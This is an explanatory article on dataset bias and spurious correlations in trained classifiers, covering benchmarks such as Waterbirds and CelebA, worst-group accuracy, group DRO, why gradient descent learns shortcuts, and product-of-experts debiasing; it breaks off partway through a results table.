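# Removing dataset bias from trained models without group labels

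## What dataset bias is and how its effect is measured

Dataset bias is a statistical link, in a machine-learning model's training data, between the label the model has to predict and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. A classifier can lower its training error by using such a feature, but it then makes mistakes wherever the link is weaker, absent or reversed. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists shortcuts, group robustness and simplicity bias among the problem's many names.

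The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. A model that uses only the background is therefore right on 95% of the training images without learning anything about birds.

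The bird is the core feature here because it defines the label and should determine the prediction. The background is the spurious attribute, an irrelevant feature that correlates with the label. A gull over the sea is a bias-aligned example because its background suggests the correct label, while a gull in a bamboo forest is bias-conflicting because its background suggests the wrong one. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines these terms more precisely, using an unintended decision rule based on the spurious attribute alone. Examples that this rule classifies correctly are bias-aligned, and the rest are bias-conflicting. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups.

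### Three benchmark datasets

Most research on the problem uses a handful of datasets in which the spurious attribute is known. These include Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 annotated attributes per image. The usual task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) gives the full group counts for both datasets.

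| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land background | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird, water background | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird, land background | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird, water background | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond, female | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | not blond, male | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond, female | 22,880 | 2,480 |
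| CelebA | blond, male | 1,387 | 180 |

In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it this way so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure, which they could do only because they had made the images themselves. The CelebA test set is as imbalanced as its training set.

The two datasets also differ in how well the spurious attribute predicts the label. In Waterbirds, either background nearly determines the label. In CelebA, only 5.7% of the blond people in the training set are men, but the people who are not blond split almost evenly between men and women. About 2% of the men are blond, compared with about 24% of the women, so gender predicts hair colour much better for men than for women. A classifier given only gender could do no better than always answering "not blond", which is correct for 85%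 of the training images. Nam and colleagues define a biased dataset as one where the spurious attribute $a$ leaves almost no uncertainty about the label $y$, written $H(y \mid a) \approx 0$. CelebA does not meet that condition by these counts. Networks still use gender as a cue for hair colour, as the same researchers observed, and this hurts performance on blond men.

Colored MNIST is a coloured version of MNIST, a collection of grey images of handwritten digits. Two different datasets have this name. The two-colour version comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Digits 0 to 4 are labelled 0 and digits 5 to 9 are labelled 1, and then a random 25% of the labels are flipped, so even a model that recognises every digit scores only 75%. The images are coloured red or green to correlate with the noisy labels. The strength of this correlation depends on the environment, which is a subset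 of the data in which the spurious attribute and the label are linked to a particular degree. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), colour and label disagree in 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% at test time. Each training environment has 30,000 images, so a model that uses only colour scores 85% in training and 10% at test time. Colour is therefore deliberately a better predictor than the digit during training. This makes the task harder than Waterbirds, where a model that recognised every bird would also have the lowest training error.

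The ten-colour version has one class per digit and pairs each digit with its own colour. Nam and colleagues gave 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5% of the training images the matching colour, slightly varied at random, and divided the rest evenly among the other nine colours. Their test set contains every combination of digit and colour equally often, and they call accuracy on this set unbiased accuracy. Because one test image in ten is bias-aligned, a network that uses only colour scores 10%, so they also report accuracy on the bias-conflicting images alone. In these 2020 experiments, a small network with ordinary training reached an unbiased accuracy of 77.6% when 95% of the training images were aligned, and 35.3% when 99.5% were. Ordinary training on data without the bias gave 96.4%.

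### Why average accuracy hides the failure

Average accuracy can be high even when a model fails on most bias-conflicting examples. If 95% of a test set is bias-aligned, a model that gets 98% of those examples right but only 20% of the bias-conflicting ones has an average accuracy of 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 20 = 94.1%. The rarer the group, the less its errors lower the average. A model could misclassify every blond man in the CelebA test set and lose only 0.9 percentage points of average accuracy.

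Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups, with each group measured separately. It does not depend on how common each group is, so it reveals failures on rare groups that average accuracy can hide. It is also a lower bound on average accuracy when the model is used on data with different group proportions, as long as the distribution of examples within each group stays the same.

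In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way on both photo datasets. Its average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, while its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. (They weighted the Waterbirds average by the training proportions because the test set is balanced.) In 2026 Luo and colleagues reported average and worst-group accuracies for the same architecture of 90.8% and 73.2% on Waterbirds, and 95.5% and 44.6% on CelebA. Accuracy was still lower on the worst group than on average, but the two Waterbirds baselines differ by 13 points in worst-group accuracy, which is a reason not to compare these scores across papers too closely.

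The measure is also noisy because it depends on the smallest groups. The worst group in CelebA is usually the one with 180 test images, so a single image changes the score by more than half a point. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for one CelebA result of 47.8%.

### Ordinary training and group DRO

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ over all $n$ training examples:

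$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This formula does not use groups, so ERM gives the 56 waterbirds on land a combined weight of 1.2% in the Waterbirds average.

Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average by the loss of the worst group. With $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of groups and $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$, the objective is

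$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the model with a gradient step scaled by that group's weight, so groups on which the model does badly come to dominate the training.

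Group DRO did not work by itself. A large network can memorise the whole training set, and once its loss is close to zero on every example, minimising the worst group's loss has little further effect. With standard settings, group DRO reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, the same as ERM. It helped once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more strongly or by ending training early. After tuning, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% under ERM to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 3.5 and 2.0 points. A simpler remedy, sampling every group equally often, reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% and 83.3% respectively.

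Scores like these are the usual benchmark for methods that work without group labels. In Luo and colleagues' 2026 table, group DRO still has the best CelebA result, at 88.9%.

### What group labels cost

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Waterbirds has these labels because its creators chose the background for each bird they pasted, and CelebA has them because gender is one of its 40 annotated attributes. For other datasets, somebody has to suspect that an attribute is a source of bias, define it, and label it on every image. Nam and colleagues point out that the annotators must themselves understand the bias, which can be hard. They give the example of image networks' tendency to rely on texture instead of shape. Researchers had to synthesise special images to show that this tendency existed.

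Sometimes a dataset has no label for the source of a bias because nobody could have anticipated it. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heatmaps of the network's activity showed that it had picked up on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. A dataset curator would probably not have thought to record the token's position.

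Naming every candidate attribute in advance scales poorly, since the number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. Rough guesses can still help, however. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without the gender label, instead giving group DRO the attribute "wearing lipstick" and four distractors such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four real groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true attribute and 37.8% under ERM. An imperfect substitute for group labels can evidently recover much of the gain, at least when one of the guesses is closely related to the real attribute.

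"Without group labels" can also mean two things. Many methods train without group labels but still use a validation set that has them to choose their settings. Others use no group labels anywhere, which is the stricter condition and the one that applies when the attribute is unknown. Luo and colleagues list the two kinds separately.

### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is non-causal, meaning that it comes from chance or from a third variable that drives both of the others. Bell and Wang coded 65 machine-learning papers in the first round of a literature survey and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead say that a model should use correlations that are relevant to the task, that generalise to new data, that a human would use, or that do no social or ethical harm.

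A correlation can be spurious by one criterion but not by another. The brightness of the night and the height of the tide are correlated because the moon's phase affects both. Neither causes the other, so the link is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable, and Bell and Wang remark that a model could use it to predict tides fairly well.

Waterbirds has the same ambiguity. Real waterbirds do spend more time on water, a correlation that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls world-induced. A sampling-induced correlation comes from how people gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. A classifier for a wildlife camera that stays at one lake might do well to use the background. The background counts as spurious in Waterbirds because the task is to classify the animal by its own characteristics.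 The paper notes that if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious.

Which bias there is to remove therefore depends on what "spurious" means. If it means "non-causal", identifying the bias requires causal knowledge, which a fixed collection of images seldom supplies. If it means "unstable", researchers can test the model on data from another hospital or year, but they will find no fault with a correlation that holds everywhere. If it merely means "unwanted", a hair-colour classifier that relies on gender is biased even if the share of blond men never changes, and a person has to specify what is unwanted because the data's statistics can't determine it.

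In a 2026 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Dawood, Minhas and colleagues examined deep-learning models that predict molecular properties of a tumour from microscope images. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (March 2026), they analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. A model meant to detect mutations in the gene BRAF may instead pick up microsatellite instability, a form of DNA damage that often occurs alongside them. The correlation is biological, not an accident of sampling, but a model that relies on it gives the wrong answer for patients who have one without the other. These errors matter because doctors use these markers to choose treatments.

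The researchers exposed the problem by testing the models within subgroups, such as only high-grade breast cancers or only tumours with microsatellite instability, much as one computes worst-group accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially, though the university's announcement doesn't give a figure. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* lists overall mutation burden as another factor the models relied on. Perhaps more sobering, the models scored just over 80% on some tasks, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, gave around 75%. The subgroup tests and the comparison with grade were both possible because grade and microsatellite instability had been recorded for these patients.

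## Why ordinary training learns the bias

The ERM formula does not distinguish core features from spurious ones, but this alone does not explain why ordinary training on Waterbirds produces a network that depends on the background. A network that recognised every bird would also have a training loss near zero. The bias comes partly from the data and partly from gradient descent, which lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the model's weights a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest.

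### When the attribute lowers the average loss

The simplest case is when the core feature doesn't fully determine the label. In two-colour Colored MNIST, colour predicts the noisy training labels better than the digit does, so a model that ignored colour would have a higher training loss. In *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020), a network trained on this data in the ordinary way reached 91.1% accuracy in training but 23.7% on the test set, where most of the colours are reversed. Ordinary training on grey versions of the images gave 73.0% on the test set.

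A spurious attribute can lower the loss even when the label depends only on the core feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved this for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. To measure reliance on the spurious part of an input, they replace the core part with an unrelated one, such as a truck instead of a boat in front of the same blue background. They then compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero on average without the penalty. The penalty shrinks the core weights, and the correlated spurious feature can then make up some of the lost signal. The penalty that gives the lowest test loss on data from the training distribution lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising. Tuning the penalty in the usual way therefore selects a model that uses the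 spurious feature.

These results don't cover tasks like Waterbirds, where the object's shape fully determines the label and the background adds no information. Models fail on these tasks too, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple decision rules before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. A feature along which the classes alternate in seven bands needs six.

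In the main image experiment, each image of one class had a handwritten 0 above a photo of a car, and each image of the other had a handwritten 1 above a photo of a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart. GoogLeNet, one of the four image networks tested, reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone. After the networks were trained on the stacked images, one half at a time was shuffled between test images to remove its connection with the label.

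The networks had learned to use the digits and ignore the vehicles. Shuffling the digits reduced their performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles changed almost nothing. In the main figure, the distribution of output scores after the vehicle shuffle lies on top of the original.

Shah and colleagues also found that a network can use a simple feature even when a complex one predicts the label better. They built a synthetic dataset with one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and many complex, seven-band features that each allowed 100%. Networks trained on the seven-band features alone reached 100% test accuracy. When the simple feature was present, test accuracy was about 95%, and shuffling that feature reduced it to 50%. The loss cannot explain this result, because a more accurate solution was available and the networks could learn it.

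Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets like these because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real spurious attributes are simple, but their experiments do not test this.

The strength of the effect also depends on the training algorithm. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, with Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight. On synthetic data with a complex core feature and a simple spurious one, Adam learned more of the core feature than SGD and had higher test accuracy. However, Shah and colleagues saw extreme simplicity bias with several optimisers, so changing the optimiser does not reliably prevent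 the bias.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation explains why a network may learn little beyond the feature that simplicity bias leads it to learn first. Once that feature is enough to classify most examples correctly, their loss and gradients are small, which leaves little signal for learning other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

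A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. The setup below follows the simplest dataset of Nagarajan and colleagues. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the core feature always equals $y$. The spurious feature equals $By$ with probability $p$ and $-By$ otherwise, where $B$ represents how strongly the attribute registers in the input. The model adds the two features with weights $w_c$ and $w_s$. Its margin, the score in favour of the correct label, is $m_a = w_c + Bw_s$ on bias-aligned examples and $m_b = w_c - Bw_s$ on bias-conflicting ones. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and a step size of 1, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

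$$\Delta w_c = p\,\sigma(-m_a) + (1-p)\,\sigma(-m_b)$$

$$\Delta w_s = B\,\big[\,p\,\sigma(-m_a) - (1-p)\,\sigma(-m_b)\,\big]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is one half at a margin of zero and falls towards zero as the model becomes confident and correct. The table shows training from zero weights with $p = 0.95$ and $B = 3$.

| Steps taken | $w_c$ | $w_s$ | Margin, aligned | Margin, conflicting | Next change in $w_c$ |
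|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 | 0.069 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 | 0.047 |

After one step the model classifies every aligned example correctly and every conflicting example wrongly. The second step increases the core weight by 0.059. Without the spurious feature the increase would have been 0.378, so the core feature has lost about five sixths of its learning signal. Most of what remains comes from the 5% of examples that conflict with the bias, and without them the increase would be 0.010. The model needs 23 steps to classify the conflicting examples correctly, but would need only one if it used the core feature alone.

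Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this for wide networks, which they approximate as linear in their weights. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of two features whose learning is coupled, and let $z_2^*$ be the trained network's response to the second. If the first feature is stronger, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2} < 0,$$

so strengthening it further weakens the response to the other.

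Their main figure shows the same effect in a network with 500 hidden units, trained on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes with a narrow gap. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

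They also tested the mechanism by trying to prevent it. Their method, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores, so the network can't reduce its loss by becoming extremely confident in one feature. On Colored MNIST, this raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network had still learned the colour. On blank images with reversed colours, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it was less confident in the colour, so the digit could outweigh it when both were present. However, they chose the method's settings using the test environment, so the score reflects favourable conditions.

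Pezeshki and colleagues note that gradient starvation can help when the dominant feature also works on new data, because ignoring weaker features can protect a network from overfitting.

### Why longer training may not help

With unlimited training, the two-weight model approaches the max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes and here ignores the spurious feature. But it does so extremely slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the spurious contribution, relative to the core contribution, shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after training time $t$, so halving it requires squaring the training time. This relative contribution is also larger the more often the attribute agrees with the label. They call this failure statistical skew because it comes from the unequal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples.

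To isolate the effect of group imbalance in neural networks, researchers made two copies of each training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the image's class and one with a spurious feature that conflicted with it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so it can't change which boundary separates the classes with the widest gap. Yet networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature at test time, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos.

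The other failure mode, geometric skew, remains even after unlimited training. It depends on the empirical observation that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples, probably because a larger sample contains more unusual ones. A classifier that uses only core features has to separate the whole dataset with them. One that also uses the spurious attribute gets most of the margin on aligned examples from that attribute with little added weight, and needs the core features mainly for the few conflicting examples. The second classifier therefore has smaller weights overall, and the max-margin classifier is by definition the one with the smallest weights for a given margin.

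Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $\|w_{\min}\|$ be the size of the core weights needed for the conflicting examples alone, and $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ the size needed for all examples. For a spurious feature of $\pm1$, the classifier's spurious weight is at least

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\|w_{\min}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|}.$$

If the ratio is 0.01, the spurious weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the attribute then lowers an aligned example's margin by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. The exact result holds for linear classifiers, but the researchers use the same geometric argument to explain several failures of deep networks.

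### Large models and memorisation

An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example, so it can use the spurious attribute for the majority and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this by varying model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained the same type of network on CelebA at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they used a simpler classifier with 1 to 10,000 random features computed from a pretrained network. They weighted the loss so that every group counted equally.

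In their main figure, average test error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error rose. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 random features, while models that fitted the training data perfectly had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. The large models made no training errors on the rare groups, so they must have fitted those examples in a way that did not generalize to new ones. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every model size.

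The proposed explanation is that training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. Suppose there are 3,000 training examples, 300 of them bias-conflicting, and that noise makes the core feature misleading in 16% of all examples. A model that uses a noise-free spurious feature has to memorise the 300 exceptions, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise about 480. If half the examples were bias-conflicting, a model using the spurious feature would have to memorise 1,500, so using the core feature would require less memorisation. In simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature. With balanced groups, larger models did better.

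This also explains why giving rare examples more weight may not help. In the linear case that Sagawa and colleagues analyse, a model that can fit all the data converges to the same max-margin classifier with or without the extra weight. Removing majority examples does change the solution. When they cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, leaving 3.4% of the training data, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

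### Bias amplification without a spurious attribute

A gap between groups doesn't always come from a spurious attribute. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found that a model can do worse on one group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for the model. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, developed a mathematical theory that reproduces this finding. Here "bias" means any difference in test error between two groups. To measure amplification, they compare one model $\hat f$ trained on both groups with separate models $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ trained on one group each. With $R_g$ for the expected test error on group $g$, the ratio is

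$$\text{amplification} = \frac{|R_2(\hat f) - R_1(\hat f)|}{|R_2(\hat f_2) - R_1(\hat f_1)|}$$

A ratio above 1 means that joint training widens the gap. The theory covers linear regression on randomly projected data, a simplified stand-in for a neural network whose size is easy to vary. In one set of experiments with balanced groups, models with more parameters than training examples generally widened the gap, and more so as training went on. Smaller models generally narrowed it. With very short training or strong regularisation, the ratio stayed near 1, so stopping early can limit the widening.

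Training one network on both groups can also help the worse-off group. Subramonian and colleagues coloured digits red or green at random, then flipped 5% of the red digits' labels and 25% of the green ones'. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different test errors, while a network trained on both had similar errors on each, because it also learned to read green digits from the more accurately labelled red ones.

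The theory assumes a linear model and roughly normally distributed data, so its exact thresholds may not apply to deep networks. It still shows that low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a model relies on a spurious attribute, because the group may be harder to classify or have noisier labels.

### The assumption behind most later methods

Most methods that work without group labels rely on the idea from this research that a network learns the bias earlier and more easily than the core feature. If so, the examples a network gets wrong early in training are mostly bias-conflicting, and an algorithm can find them without group labels. Nam and colleagues based *Learning from Failure* on loss curves that showed networks learning the bias first.

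The theory behind the assumption is recent and still limited. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a small network trained with SGD on inputs that are each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, so neither predicts the label alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, and the remaining inputs are noise. They prove that the network's weight on the shortcut grows exponentially fast and then suppresses learning of the correct rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on those where it conflicts, even when there is roughly enough data for the network to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent.

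The full proof applies only when $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When $\lambda$ stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule in a separate set of neurons while retaining the shortcut.

The order isn't the same for every dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for the spurious feature to be learned faster early in training, again for networks approximated as linear in their weights:

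$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The spurious feature has to be only about 1% stronger than the core feature at 99.5% agreement, but 67% stronger at 80%. The assumption is more likely to fail when the correlation is weak or the core feature is the simpler of the two. In the stacked-image experiment, for example, if the digit were the core feature and the vehicle the spurious attribute, the networks would never have relied on the bias.

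A model can also rely on a bias that it did not learn first. In the two-weight model with $B = 1$ instead of 3, the first step gives the core feature a weight of 0.50 and the spurious feature 0.45. The model now classifies all training examples correctly, so there are no errors to help identify the examples that conflict with the bias. But it would fail on conflicting examples if the spurious feature were twice as strong at test time.

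*Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where the assumption that bias is easier to learn probably fails. Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained networks on ten-colour Colored MNIST with different shares of bias-conflicting images. When these made up 0.5% of the images, ordinary training reached an unbiased accuracy of 43.7% and Learning from Failure reached 60.4%. At 20%, ordinary training reached 94.9% and Learning from Failure only 70.2%. They conclude that the bias was probably no longer easier to learn than the digit. The scores don't prove this, since they measure final accuracy and not the order of learning, but they show that a method built on the assumption can do much worse than ordinary training when the bias is weak. Vandenhirtz and colleagues add that the field has no theoretical definition of "ease of learning", which makes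 the assumption hard to check on a new dataset.

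## Product-of-experts ensembles

A product-of-experts ensemble makes a spurious attribute much less useful to a network during training by pairing the network with a second model that already uses the attribute. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, developed the method for biases that researchers can describe in advance. It has three steps:

1. Train a biased model $b$ that receives only the features known to carry the bias, such as the first few words of a question about a picture.
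2. Freeze $b$ and train the main model $f$ on the complete examples. For each example, multiply the two models' class probabilities, rescale the products to sum to one, and compute the loss from the result.
3. Discard $b$ and use $f$ alone.

With $f_k$ and $b_k$ for the probabilities that the two models give to class $k$, the ensemble's prediction during training is

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(\log f + \log b), \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{f_k\, b_k}{\sum_j f_j\, b_j}$$

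The method needs no group labels, but in this form someone must know the bias well enough to build $b$. Work from 2020 removed this requirement by using a deliberately weak model as $b$.

### Why the probabilities are multiplied

The product follows from Bayes' rule and one assumption. Let $x^b$ be the part of the input that carries the bias and $x^{-b}$ everything else. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(y \mid x) &\propto p(y \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid y, x^{-b}) \\
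&= p(y \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid y) \\
&\propto p(y \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(y \mid x^b)}{p(y)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is Bayes' rule. The second assumes that $x^b$ and $x^{-b}$ are conditionally independent given the label, which means that among examples with the same label, one part of the input does not help predict the other. The third applies Bayes' rule again and drops $p(x^b)$, which is the same for every class.

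If all classes are equally common, $p(y)$ is constant, so the best prediction from the whole input is the prediction from the bias multiplied by the prediction from everything else. Since $b$ supplies the first factor, the ensemble's loss is lowest when $f$ equals the second, $p(y \mid x^{-b})$. Training $f$ directly on $x^{-b}$ would be simpler, but there is usually no way to remove the bias from a sentence or a picture.

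Suppose the bird in a Waterbirds picture gives odds of 4 to 1 for "waterbird" and the lake behind it gives odds of 19 to 1. Multiplying them gives combined odds of 76 to 1. If the biased model $b$ contributes the 19, the main model only has to contribute the 4, and its answer should stay the same if a forest replaces the lake.

Clark and colleagues left out the factor $p(y)$ in all their experiments, because the classes were balanced in some datasets and they wanted to remove the effect of class frequency in the others.

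### How the product changes the gradient

Let $z_k$ be the main model's logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The ensemble's loss on an example with label $y$ is

$$L = -\log \hat p_y = -(z_y + \log b_y) + \log \sum_j b_j\, e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_k$ is $b_k e^{z_k} / \sum_j b_j e^{z_j}$, which is $\hat p_k$. The gradient is therefore

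$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \hat p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Ordinary training has the same formula with $f_k$ in place of $\hat p_k$.

Suppose a task has three classes and the main model $f$ has learned nothing yet, so it gives each class a probability of one third. The ensemble's prediction then equals $b$. Without a biased model, the gradient on the correct logit would be 0.33 − 1 = −0.67. If $b$ gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, the gradient shrinks to −0.10 and the example has little influence. If $b$ gives it only 0.05, the gradient is −0.95 and the example has more influence than in ordinary training.

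The bias model $b$ also changes the gradients on the wrong classes. If it puts 0.90 on one wrong class, the gradient on that class's logit is 0.90 instead of 0.33, so the example trains $f$ specifically against the answer that the bias suggests.

The two-weight model used earlier to illustrate gradient starvation shows the effect on learning. In that example, 95% of the training data were bias-aligned, and ordinary training needed 23 steps to classify the bias-conflicting examples correctly. Now add a biased model that gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever class the spurious feature suggests. The first step changes the weights by

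$$\Delta w_c = 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

$$\Delta w_s = 3\,(0.95 \times 0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.95) = 0$$

The gradients from the many aligned examples and the few conflicting ones now cancel on the spurious weight, so it doesn't change. After this single step, $f$ alone classifies every example correctly.

However, the core weight grew by only 0.095, compared with 0.5 in the first step of ordinary training. Clark and colleagues see this as a limitation. The main model learns little from the examples that $b$ already gets right, which in effect leaves it with less training data. They would prefer a method that makes the main model solve those examples in some other way, but a loss computed only from the two models' outputs can't do that.

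### Tests on language and images

Most tests of these ensembles use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, has 392,702 training pairs. Crowd workers wrote its hypotheses and often negated the premise to write a contradiction, so words such as "not" and "never" correlate with the contradiction label. Pairs whose sentences share many words are more often entailments.

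McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test set in 2019 to expose models' reliance on words shared between premise and hypothesis. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but half of the 30,000 hypotheses do not follow from their premises. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". Models only classify whether the hypothesis follows, so guessing scores 50%. The entailed pairs are called bias-aligned, and the rest are bias-conflicting.

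Agrawal and colleagues made VQA-CP v2 in 2018 by dividing an existing dataset of questions about pictures into training and test sets with different typical answers. The most common answer to questions beginning "What sport" is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set, so a model that ignores the picture does badly. The biased model for this dataset receives only the question type, one of 65 categories based on the question's opening words.

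Clark and colleagues also built three synthetic versions of MNLI by putting a digit in front of each hypothesis. Each digit stands for one of the three labels, and the digits are random in the test set.

- **Indicator:** The digit matches the label in 80% of the training pairs.
- **Excluder:** The digit matches the label in only 3% of the training pairs, so it nearly always rules out one answer.
- **Dependent:** A second digit, at the end of the hypothesis, shows whether the first is reliable. In 80% of the pairs it is 0 and the first digit matches the label nine times out of ten. In the remaining 20% it is 1 and the first digit is random.

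The biased model receives only the first digit in all three. The table gives the 2019 results as percent accuracy on each test set. Reweighting is a simpler alternative that uses no product and instead multiplies each example's ordinary loss by $1 - b_y$. The learned-mixin rows are variants of the product.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent | VQA-CP v2 | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
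| Ordinary | 69.36 | 68.06 | 63.23 | 39.18 | 62.40 |
| Reweighting | 75.44 | 70.36 | 69.81 | 40.06 | 69.19 |
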